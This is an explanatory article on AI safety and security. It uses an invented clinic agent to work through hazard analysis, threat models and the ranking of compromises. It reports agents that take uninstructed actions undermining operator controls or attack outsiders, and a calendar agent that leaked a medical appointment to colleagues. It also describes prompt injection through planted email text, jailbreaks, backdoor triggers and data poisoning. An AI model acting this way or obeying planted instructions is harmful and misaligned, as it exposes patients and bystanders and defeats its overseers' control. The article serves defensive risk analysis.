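# Safety and security of AI systems: protecting users and third parties, and resisting hacking and compromise

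## What safety and security mean for an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, for goals that people have set. Such systems read medical scans, help to steer cars and answer letters. Some of them, known as agents, also act through tools such as email, code or machinery. Any AI system can hurt people, including people who never chose to use it, either because it makes a mistake or because somebody has tampered with it. Engineers and lawmakers divide the problem into safety, which concerns the harm a system does to people, and security, which concerns how well it withstands attempts to subvert it. The two overlap, and specialists disagree about the boundary between them. This disagreement matters in practice because nobody tests for a failure when each team thinks the other is responsible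 for it.

### The principle, the parties and the properties

Codes of AI ethics often treat safety and security together. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 sets of AI principles and sorted the recurring ideas into eight themes, one of them "Safety and Security". Under that theme, a safe system performs as its makers intended, and a secure system resists compromise by unauthorized people.

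*Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* is part of a Recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The G20 drew its own AI principles from that Recommendation in 2019, and the OECD revised it in May 2024. Under the principle, AI systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". People should also be able to override, repair or decommission a system that threatens undue harm. Because the principle covers foreseeable misuse, an operator cannot excuse a failure by saying that users should have behaved better. The OECD sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. It points to existing law, such as consumer protection, and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. It calls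 robustness, security and safety "interlinked" and does not distinguish between them, giving the example of a connected car or home appliance that becomes dangerous through poor digital security.

Dubai's non-binding principles are more explicit about who is to be safe. Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital-government body, treats the "safety and security of the people, be they operators, end-users or other parties" as paramount, and in the next line calls for AI systems to be "verifiably secure". The word "security" is applied first to people and then to machines, a typical example of how loosely it is used.

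Suppose a medical practice runs a clinic assistant, an AI agent that reads incoming email, looks up patients' records, books appointments and sends replies. The company that built the agent is the developer. The practice is the operator because it puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. If the practice had also built the agent, it would be both developer and operator. The receptionist who gives the agent tasks is a user, and so is a patient who relies on its replies. The patient's sister, whose name and illness appear in the family history, is a third party. She has never dealt with the agent or agreed to anything, but she could lose a good deal if it sends the file to the wrong address. Organisations can also be third parties, such as a hospital that receives false referrals or a business whose server the agent overloads. Smart Dubai defines its "AI subject" as a natural person,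 which would exclude the hospital and the business.

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) applies these properties to AI.

- Confidentiality means that restricted information reaches only those entitled to it. Neural networks memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker who questions a finished model in the right way can recover large chunks word for word.
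- Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without authority. An attacker who slips a few doctored examples into the training data can leave a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. "Sponge examples", inputs that attackers craft to burn as much energy and time as possible, can slow a model down for everybody else.

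These are all properties of a system and its data, and a failure in one of them may or may not hurt a person. The competing definitions of safety and security differ in how they connect such failures to harm.

### Three places to draw the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, using an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line, along with a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with S. If noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost always differ, and Bob knows not to trust the message.

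A checksum does not stop an attacker, Eve, who wants to change Alice's message to Bob. Eve can substitute her own message and compute its checksum with the same public formula, so Bob's comparison succeeds. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. Without k, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her altered message.

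Both devices check that a message arrived unchanged, but they rest on different assumptions about why it might have changed. Lin and colleagues base their definitions on that difference. AI safety is a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A language model that gives wrong medical advice because its training data were poor has failed at safety. It has failed at security if an attacker steers it by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user or operator. This distinction is attractive because it sorts problems by the tools that solve them.

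Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting, with safety protecting the outside world from the system and security protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Intent still matters historically in their account, because security researchers have mostly studied attackers and safety researchers have mostly studied accidents. But a single event can now involve a security failure, when somebody tampers with a model, and then a safety failure, when the model misbehaves and a bystander gets hurt. Their distinction also works better than one based on intent when people's motives are hard to classify. When Microsoft put its chatbot Tay online in 2016, some of the people who fed it hostile inputs may have been attackers and others were merely amusing themselves, but the chatbot's output was offensive either way.

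The most recent distinction comes from three United States agencies: the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the signals-intelligence service NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). On 16 October 2026 they published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review, the agencies classify incidents by the AI's role. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or the information in it. An "SI control incident" originates with the AI, when at least one agent takes a significant, uninstructed action that undermines the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, so an agent that obeys an attacker's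 injected prompt counts as instructed, as does a model with a deliberate backdoor.

"SI" here stands for "super intelligence", and it means AI. The name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, websites, reports and other non-statutory material, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. According to a law firm's alert in Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. A spam filter would qualify. The order also gave the president's science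 adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, so the scope may change. Older federal documents keep the old term, and other writers still use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, as Smart Dubai does when it asks for rules on superintelligence "if developed". Readers who assume that meaning in an American document of October 2026 will badly misjudge what it covers.

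Not everyone separates AI safety from AI security. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use among the risks that safety covers, as Lin and colleagues note, while ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Some security specialists go further and treat AI safety as a part of AI security.

This would be a quarrel about dictionaries if money and law did not follow the words. Qi and colleagues collect several cases where they did:

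- A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly refused to fund work on securing them against adversaries.
- The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management regime for medical devices, and still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. Congress legislated on the same point in 2022.
- In one developer's long technical report on its language model, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of the AI.
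- Chinese and Russian each have a single word (*anquan*, *bezopasnost*) for both ideas, which complicated talks on nuclear weapons. American officials could often share safety techniques, but sharing security techniques risked exposing weaknesses of their own.

### Four hard cases

Difficult cases show whether a definition is useful. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a hackable car and a biased medical tool. Qi and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a user's input that gets a model to ignore its guardrails (the trained behaviours, filters and rules meant to stop harmful output). The three agencies had in mind an agent that attacks outsiders.

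| Case | By intent | By what is protected | By target or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that drives well but that a stranger can hack | Safe, not secure | Not secure; a crash after a hack is also a safety failure | No incident yet; under attack, the car is the target |
| A biased diagnostic tool that nobody can breach | Secure, not safe | Secure, not safe | No incident of either kind |
| A jailbreak whose output is useless | Security failure | Security failure with little effect on safety | The system is the target |
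| An agent that attacks outsiders unprompted | Safety failure | Safety failure for the agent, security failure for the victim | The system is the source |

A car that can be hacked is a problem for separating safety from security by intent. Lin and colleagues are willing to describe such a car as safe under normal conditions, and on their definitions they are right. But a buyer who asks whether a car is safe wants to know whether it will kill somebody. If a hacker can take over the brakes, "safe" is an odd answer, however well the car works otherwise. Lin and colleagues accept that a hijacking can lead to a safety failure, but their definition still lets a manufacturer certify the car as safe without considering that possibility.

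The target/source distinction does not cover the diagnostic tool. Nobody has attacked the tool, and it is still under control, doing what its operator installed it to do but doing it worse for some patients than for others. NIST seems aware of the gap. Its staff are considering a two-part revision of their general incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The reason, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is that a technically secure system can still cause harm. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of NIST slides, adds the role of deceiver to those of target and source. In this role, an AI writes better phishing messages for an attacker or runs a decoy for a defender. A model that helps a fraudster in this way may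 be entirely intact and under control.

People disagree more than they should about whether a jailbreak matters when its output is useless. Critics of jailbreak research pointed out that a model talked into explaining how to build a bomb gave naive and impractical instructions, so nobody was in greater danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a property the system is supposed to have, so breaking it is a failure whatever the model then produces. Both claims can be true. The argument for studying harmless jailbreaks is that the harm depends on what the model knows, which grows from one model to the next, while the weakness in the guardrail may well remain. That is a good reason to repair the weakness early, but it does not show that an operator with two engineers and a leaking patient database should start there.

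If safety and security are distinguished by intent, an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer unprompted is a safety problem, because the adversaries Lin and colleagues list are people: hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders. But the remedies include least privilege (giving a system only the access its present task needs), monitoring and sealed networks, which are all security tools. In this case, the distinction by intent no longer matches each kind of problem with its own tools, which was its main advantage.

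The target/source distinction handles the unprompted agent well, since the agencies wrote it for incidents like those that leading laboratories disclosed during 2026. But if the agent breaks into the same computer and takes the same files because of a sentence that an attacker planted in a web page, the agencies' definition no longer counts this as a control incident. The distinction makes no difference to the owner of the stolen files. An executive at a security company objects, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the definition leaves out misled agents, and that the practices are written for laboratories and offer little to the organisations their agents harm. He has services to sell to such victims, but his objection still has force. In the agencies' defence, they were writing for people who must repair a system, and a misled agent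 needs a different repair from one that departed from its task unaided. They also accept that one event can be both kinds of incident.

### Defining safety by who is protected

From here on, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm to people or their interests, whatever the cause. Security means that a system's data, behaviour and availability withstand people trying to subvert them. A system is compromised when an attacker has gained information from it, or influence over it, that they had no right to. These definitions are closest to those of Qi and colleagues, but they put people first and deliberately leave out the cause of harm.

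Safety should cover harm whatever its cause, mainly because people suffer the same harm whether an engineer made a mistake, an attacker broke in or an agent strayed from its task. A definition that depends on the cause also requires knowing the cause, which is often unknown when it matters most. In the first hour after the clinic assistant has sent two hundred records to an unknown address, nobody at the practice can tell whether a fault or a planted instruction was responsible. If safety covers only accidents, the staff cannot yet say whether they have a safety problem, even though they know that two hundred patients need help.

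Lin and colleagues reply that attackers and accidents call for different methods, and that using one word for both makes people more likely to choose the wrong ones. They are right about the methods. But intent is a property of the threat, so a team can record it in the threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. The team can then use different methods for attacks and accidents while treating both as matters of the patient's safety.

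A definition of safety this wide carries the opposite risk of leaving no separate place for security. Security should remain a separate property because a jailbreak can succeed even when its output is useless. An attacker can compromise a system today and hurt nobody until next year, and a team that counts only injuries would miss the compromise until then.

"Unacceptable" is imprecise, like "unreasonable" in the OECD's wording, and engineers can't settle its meaning alone. Cars kill people every day, yet we allow them on the road. To apply the term, someone has to state how much harm, and to whom, is too much. Third parties who never agreed to the risk have the strongest claim to be heard in that decision.

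### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The difference in method has an exact form. Let θ stand for everything the developer can choose about a system, x for a situation the system meets in ordinary use, and L(θ, x) for the harm that results. Situations arise with certain frequencies, and D is the distribution that describes them. Preventing accidents is then a matter of choosing θ to

minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D,

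where E stands for the average over D. An attacker does not draw from D. Out of the set A of inputs that he is able to supply, he picks the one that does the most damage, and the developer has to choose θ to

minimise max L(θ, a), with a ranging over A.

Qi and colleagues describe the accident problem as risk minimisation and the attack problem as a minimax game, and they observe that the usual way of training guardrails addresses the first. A developer collects a large set of forbidden requests and trains the model until it rarely complies with them. This lowers the average harm across those requests but gives little assurance about a request later designed to get past the guardrail.

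They also remark that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day across many clinics, and one request in a million happens to contain an odd combination of words that makes the assistant send a record to the wrong person, causing £50,000 of harm. Ordinary use triggers the fault about once in a hundred days, at an average cost of five pence per request, and a sensible manager might leave it alone for a while. But an attacker who finds the combination can cause £50,000 of harm with every request. He could send a hundred in an afternoon and do as much damage as 27 years of ordinary use.

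The fault hasn't changed. The one-in-a-million figure measured how rarely people who mean no harm trigger it by accident, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who triggers it on purpose.

If the developer removes half the triggers, the average loss falls by about half, but the worst loss stays at £50,000 until every trigger an attacker can find is gone. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence once a single adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) gets through. That is a fair judgement of its security, but it can be quite wrong about the defence as a whole. Qi and colleagues cite an image-recognition result from Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made the classifier substantially more robust to common image corruptions. Similarly, a filter that any determined attacker can beat may be worth having for the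 many users who are not attacking anything. Buyers need separate scores for the filter's safety and security, so a vendor who quotes only the more flattering score leaves out information they need.

Both formulas depend on inputs that are hard to get right. D comes from past experience, which includes few rare disasters, so an average over it can miss the event that matters most. The worst case depends on which attacks A includes. If A includes only the attacks the developer has thought of, the maximum comes out too low. If A includes every imaginable attack, the maximum is the most harm the system's permissions allow, which training cannot reduce but tighter permissions can. An assistant that cannot send records outside the practice poses less risk under both formulas, so limiting permissions is among the most worthwhile measures available.

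Safety and security can also overlap in practice. Adversarial training, a standard way to harden image classifiers, chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ)], where L is the loss and δ is a small change an attacker may make to an ordinary input x. This expression is the average, over ordinary inputs, of the highest loss that such a change can cause.

### How safety and security help and hinder each other

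Safety depends on security most obviously when the safety measures can themselves be attacked. A guardrail that refuses dangerous requests stops people who ask plainly and accept the refusal. Determined people rephrase, so a developer who wants to prevent misuse has to defend the guardrail as well as train it. This dependence grows with the possible harm. When a failure would be catastrophic, a low average level of harm offers little reassurance, and Qi and colleagues argue that security must then limit the damage even in the worst case.

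Safety work also improves security, though people notice this less. Many attacks begin with an ordinary defect. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a predictable bias, which a propagandist can learn and exploit, and a model that trusts its input so much that it follows instructions from any source. Fixing such defects for honest users also leaves attackers less to exploit. But a patch for one harmful behaviour may open a subtler way around another defence, so passing security tests before a safety fix does not show that the system would still pass them afterwards.

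Safety and security can conflict even when everyone means well. Openness about how a system works helps engineers and outside reviewers find faults sooner, but it helps attackers find them too. Watermarks that identify machine-made text or pictures raise another conflict. An attacker with enough information can strip a watermark from text, since for any marked passage there is an unmarked one with the same meaning. Qi and colleagues still see value in watermarks, because most people who pass on a machine-made picture are not trying to hide where it came from. A security team that rejected watermarks because they can be removed would lose that benefit, but a legislator would be wrong to rely on them to stop forgers.

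The sharpest conflict is over accuracy. Adversarial training and a related technique, randomised smoothing, make a model harder to fool but often less accurate at its ordinary work. Qi and colleagues also cite evidence that making a model more robust against attackers can make it less robust to natural changes in the data. Suppose that hardening a diagnostic tool causes three extra errors in every hundred scans. If the tool reads images only from the hospital's own scanner, over a closed network, patients bear those errors for protection against an attacker who may have no way in. The protection might justify the errors if the tool accepts images by email from anybody. The hospital can't determine which situation it faces by examining the model alone, because that depends on who can reach the tool, what they could gain from fooling it, and who would get the wrong diagnosis if they succeeded.

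## Working out who could be harmed and by what route

Before building anything, a team can work out who could reach the system, what they could gain and who would be harmed. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which works back from a harm to its causes, while security engineers use threat modelling, which works forward from an attacker. An agent that handles a medical practice's post, for example, needs both kinds of analysis.

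### The clinic assistant and the people around it

The clinic assistant is an invented example, but its powers are ordinary for an office agent. It reads 400 messages a day from outside the practice and handles records, appointments and replies. It can't prescribe medicines, but it forwards requests to pharmacies for repeats of those a doctor has already approved.

The system's users include the receptionists, the patients who write to it, and the doctors and nurses who read its summaries. The pharmacists who fill the requests are also users because they rely directly on its output, although nobody asked them whether they wanted to.

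The third parties take longer to list:

- patients who only ever telephone, whose records the assistant can open all the same;
- relatives in other people's family histories, like the patient's sister;
- carers, children and former partners whose names and addresses are in the notes;
- hospitals and other organisations on the receiving end of its mail.

A patient who emails the practice can see from the notice at the foot of the reply that a machine wrote it, and can ask to deal with a person instead. The patient's sister, who never agreed to anything, doesn't see the notice and has no setting to change. The practice logs what the assistant does, but she can't read the logs, so if her medical history goes to the wrong address she will probably never find out.

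Any safeguard that depends on an alert user, such as a warning or a confirmation button, therefore does little to protect her. Complaints are a poor measure of harm to third parties because people don't complain about harms they don't know about, so the developer and the operator have to look for those harms themselves.

### Following one loss from start to finish

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the late 2000s. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a computer, pilot or manager responsible for keeping the system within limits gave the wrong command or none. Older methods look for a part that breaks and trace the consequences.

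Thomas (2024) illustrates the method with a spacecraft lander. The legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal, so the computer disables the thrusters in mid-air. No part has to break, which is one reason the method suits AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can lead to a hazard even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

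Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the work into four steps. Suppose the practice wants to know how a prescription request could go to the wrong pharmacy and what would happen if it did.

The first step is to list the losses that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Three will do here:

- L-1: injury to any person, or death.
- L-2: private information in the hands of someone with no right to it.
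- L-3: loss of money by a patient, the practice or anybody else.

The team then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. H-1 is "a patient's prescription request is at a pharmacy the patient does not use". It could lead to all three losses, but on a given day it may lead to none, because the patient may have a fortnight's tablets left. The method separates hazards from losses because the practice controls where the request goes but not how many tablets the patient has. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, and advise against blaming a component or using the word "unsafe" in any of them.

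Reversing the hazard gives the first constraint, which is that every request must go to the pharmacy the patient currently uses. The second is that if a request doesn't reach that pharmacy, the practice must find out and get the medicine to the patient before the old supply runs out.

In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who controls whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. Doctors approve the medicines, a manager sets the assistant's permissions, receptionists can overrule the assistant, the assistant forwards requests, and the pharmacist dispenses. The diagram shows that the only feedback from a pharmacy is an acknowledgement that the request arrived. The wrong pharmacy sends the same acknowledgement as the right one, so everybody at the practice sees a success even when the request went to the wrong pharmacy.

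The third step takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* allows four ways:

- Not giving the command: the assistant forwards nothing although the patient is about to run out.
- Giving it: the assistant forwards the request to pharmacy A while the patient uses pharmacy B.
- Giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the assistant forwards the request before it has read a later message in which the patient names a new pharmacy.
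- Stopping too soon or going on too long: this applies to continuous commands such as braking, so a single request can't fail in this way.

Each entry has to state its context, because forwarding a request is harmless in most circumstances. Timing needs particular attention with AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* warns that timing errors are hard to overcome when the machine is much faster than the people who supervise it. For example, a receptionist who can overrule the assistant may see a request only after the assistant has forwarded it.

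The fourth and last step of STPA is to identify causes. STPA-Sec, the security extension that Young and Leveson presented in 2013, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate acts to the fourth. For the request that goes to pharmacy A, the accidental causes include a record that nobody updated when the patient moved house, two pharmacies with almost the same name, and a message that refers only to "my usual chemist". A receptionist who has seen the assistant get a thousand requests right may also have stopped checking. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* treats such over-reliance as a separate cause, alongside misread outputs and technical faults.

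Nearly every cause on both lists, including the hostile ones, works by giving the assistant false information about which pharmacy the patient uses, just as the vibrating legs gave the lander false information. In the hostile cases, someone might write in the patient's name and ask for a change of pharmacy, either to collect the drugs or to learn what they are. Someone might plant an instruction in an attachment, which the assistant then follows. A dishonest pharmacy employee might change an address in the directory to bring in business.

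Suppose a man takes tablets that have kept him free of seizures for years. On Friday afternoon, with two tablets left, he asks the practice's assistant for more. It sends the request to a pharmacy in the town he left in the spring and receives an acknowledgement. On Saturday his new pharmacy has nothing for him and the practice is closed. On Monday he has a seizure while driving to work and hits a cyclist who has never heard of the practice or its assistant.

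The analysis suggests two repairs. First, the practice could confirm any change of pharmacy with the patient, using a telephone number already on file, before acting on it. This would stop most impostors and planted instructions, but it would not have helped the man with epilepsy, because his record was out of date and nobody had asked for a change. The second repair, which he needed, is to add the missing feedback, for instance by requiring the pharmacy to confirm that he is a current customer before it accepts the request.

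### What STPA has found in AI systems

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to a large language model (LLM) agent much like the clinic assistant. The agent resolves calendar clashes with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The researchers first identify the direct stakeholder, who is the user, and the indirect ones, who are the other people at the meetings. They then list what each stakeholder values and define a matching loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value prompt notice, so another is a late update.

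In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The AI agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The harm came from combining a calendar-reading tool with an email-sending tool, without any attack. Each tool was useful and apparently harmless alone.

This agent would have passed a checklist of known attacks, and Doshi and colleagues observe that most research on controlling how information flows through agents concentrates on prompt injection. The example is only weak evidence that their method works better than a checklist, because they devised it themselves and report no trial of a checklist beside their analysis. A decent privacy checklist might well have covered medical details in emails. Their method also takes into account what the user's co-workers want. An agent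 that must write to everyone about every change has many chances to include too much, and a team will see that conflict only if it has written down both the co-workers' wish to be informed and the user's wish for privacy.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a physical system, a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. The researchers used STPA together with SHARD, a method in which analysts ask whether each service could be missing, uncalled for, early, late or wrong in value. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, with no failed component. These findings can't all be credited to STPA, since "early" and "late" are among SHARD's own prompts. But a team that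 had only asked which parts might break would have missed many of these hazards.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that STPA-Sec neglects problems that matter for security but not for safety, such as confidentiality. This seems only partly right, since a team can list a leak as a loss, as Leveson and Thomas do in their own examples. But the method's diagram shows who commands whom, and a copy of a patient's record can travel where no command goes, such as into an error log or to the company that hosts the model. Analysts therefore need a second diagram that shows where the data goes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) includes STPA-Priv, a privacy version of the method, in its survey.

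The larger obstacle is labour. Hong (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, notes that teams building machine-learning products rarely use STPA or its older alternatives because the work is slow and depends on experienced specialists. Hong proposes that language models do part of it, with people supervising the critical steps. That would help a small developer, but the drafting tool then needs its own analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of this whole class of tools, carried out by the makers of one. The hazards included unlogged model calls, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the result. The last hazard doesn't require an attacker, since a developer who describes the product too favourably will also skew the analysis in its favour.

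An analysis also goes out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as one of its constraints for advanced AI that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. The practice has reason to reopen the analysis when the underlying model changes version, even if the supplier calls it a routine upgrade.

### Who would attack, and with what

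STPA does not identify who would have a reason to forge a change of pharmacy, so the practice's threat model has a row for each plausible attacker.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraudster | Money, or records to sell | Can email the practice | Nothing about this assistant | Cheap tools and thousands of targets |
| A patient's former partner | Her new address or next appointment | Can email, and can pass for her | Her date of birth, history and habits | Time and persistence |
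| Dishonest employee | Drugs, gossip or revenge | A staff login | How the practice checks requests | Little money, many quiet afternoons |
| Criminal group | A ransom | Stolen passwords, or a way into a supplier | Learns the system over weeks | Skilled people and money |

The former partner knows nothing about machine learning, but he is the most dangerous person in the table for one patient. Security teams tend to rank attackers by technical skill, which would put him near the bottom.

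NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) supplies a common vocabulary for much of this. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system completely, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interface as everyone else. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only that interface, and it recommends white-box analysis to test the worst case. Keeping secret which model the assistant uses therefore gives little protection.

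NIST describes four kinds of access that an attacker may have to a system that generates text: control of some of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of documents and web pages that the model reads as it runs, or only the ability to send it queries. The assistant's 400 daily messages are documents that it reads as it runs, so anybody with the practice's email address already has the access that prompt injection requires.

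NIST then sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. Three of its four goals correspond to the familiar trio of availability, integrity and confidentiality, though NIST calls the last one privacy, and the fourth is misuse. Between them they cover most of what could go wrong on purpose at the practice:

- Availability: an attacker floods the assistant with long messages, and patients can't get through to cancel or ask for medicine.
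- Integrity: an attacker makes it do its job wrongly in a way that suits him, such as sending a request to his own choice of pharmacy.
- Privacy: an attacker gets patients' records out of it, or details of the model itself.
- Misuse: a user jailbreaks it and has it write scam letters.

An attacker can use one technique for several goals. NIST lists prompt injection through outside documents under availability, integrity and privacy, so a team that sorted threats by technique would have one entry where it needs three. Goals are also easier to connect to losses, which are the focus of the practice.

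NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional attacks on the computers around a model, such as a thief guessing a receptionist's password. It also leaves out faults that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover the case of the man with epilepsy. NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends too much on the use. A team that has worked through all of NIST's categories still has to rank the attacks it has identified.

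MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against AI systems or that researchers have demonstrated. It is a useful check on a threat model. If a route into the assistant resembles a technique in the catalogue, the manager can't dismiss it as speculative. A route that isn't in the catalogue may still be a real threat, because ATLAS includes only techniques that somebody has noticed and reported.

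### Ranking the compromises

The table below ranks eight ways to compromise the assistant, first by severity and then by ease. "Severe" means that someone could die or be seriously harmed, or that many people's records could be permanently exposed. "Serious" means a substantial loss of money or care that the practice could mostly put right. Ease depends on what the attacker needs before starting.

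| Rank | Compromise | NIST goal | Who suffers | Severity | Ease for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text in an email makes the assistant send out records | Privacy | Patients and their relatives | Severe | Easy: an email |
| 2 | An impostor redirects a patient's prescriptions | Integrity | The patient, and people nearby | Severe | Moderate: some personal details |
| 3 | A former partner obtains a patient's address or appointment time | Privacy | The patient and her household | Severe | Moderate: some personal details |
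| 4 | A thief directs the assistant from a stolen staff account | Outside the taxonomy | Anyone in the records | Severe | Moderate: a password |
| 5 | A tampered model misdirects requests when a trigger appears | Integrity | Patients of many practices | Severe | Hard: a way into a supplier |
| 6 | Planted text makes the assistant send patients false bills | Integrity | Patients, then the practice | Serious | Easy: an email |
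| 7 | A flood of messages blocks the queue | Availability | Patients who need care soon | Serious | Easy: a cheap program |
| 8 | A user gets it to write scam letters | Misuse | Strangers | Minor, since other tools will do it | Easy: a conversation |

All these ratings are judgements, and a reader could fairly disagree with several. A practice with no telephone line should move the flood of messages up to "severe". The fifth and sixth rows are debatable too. The tampered model ranks above the false bills in severity, but the practice can act on false bills this week, whereas it depends on its supplier for the model, so it may reasonably work on the bills first.

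Many organisations would want a single number for each row. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), one of the older methods, encourages this. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how a team scores each possible failure for its likelihood, its severity and how easily somebody would detect it. Teams commonly multiply the three scores. The objection is that the likelihoods are invented, and that multiplying them by judgements makes the result look more reliable than it is.

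Multiplying severity by likelihood can produce a ranking that depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose a team scores both from 1 to 5. Redirected prescriptions get 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, which makes 10. The flood gets 3 and 4, which makes 12, so it ranks first. But the scores only put things in order; nobody has established that a 5 is five times as bad as a 1. If the team relabels its five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, the prescriptions score 16 × 2 = 32 and the flood 4 × 4 = 16. The ranking reverses even though the team has learnt nothing new about the practice.

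Accidental failure rates, like the one-in-a-million figure in the earlier example, don't apply to attackers, and multiplying them makes the estimate even less accurate. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will fail together once in 10,000 times only if their failures are independent, which they aren't if an attacker finds one message that defeats both. An attacker may also turn to the second row once the practice has dealt with the first, so the likelihood of the attack in one row depends partly on the defences against the others.

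Defenders of scoring reply that the practice has to decide what to spend money on first. A manager who refuses to write down a likelihood still has one in mind, and colleagues can't correct it unless they can see it. This is a good reason to write guesses down, but it doesn't justify multiplying them to get a score.

Rough numbers can be good enough if the team keeps them as ranges. Suppose the practice thinks that a leak of all its records would cost between £200,000 and £2 million, and puts the chance in any year between 1% and 10%. The expected annual loss is then between £2,000 and £200,000. If the range for the scam letters is £5 to £500, the two ranges don't overlap, so the leak ranks higher wherever the true values fall within them. If the range for the flood is £1,000 to £20,000, it overlaps with the range for the leak, and the team can't tell from these estimates which risk is larger.

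Leveson and Thomas also show a way to rank results without likelihoods, which is to trace each one back to its losses and rank by those. Used alone, this method puts a far-fetched catastrophe ahead of a daily nuisance. The table above therefore adds what the attacker would need, which someone can check, for example by finding out whether an email from a stranger reaches the model. This doesn't give the probability of an attack, however, because even an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out.

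The practice can estimate how often accidents happen because it can count them. If it forwards 60 requests a day and finds that one in 2,000 went to the wrong pharmacy, it can expect about one such error every 33 working days, and can reasonably multiply that rate by the harm. Fields with such records use probabilities freely. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* included 11 studies that used fault trees, in which each step towards a failure can be given a probability, and six that used STPA. It makes sense for the practice to multiply where it has counts, and to keep severity and ease in separate columns where it has only opinions about an attacker.

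### How a poor analysis betrays itself

A manager who buys an AI assistant will usually get the analysis from the company that sells it. She may not be able to judge the technical content, but she can spot some faults without technical expertise.

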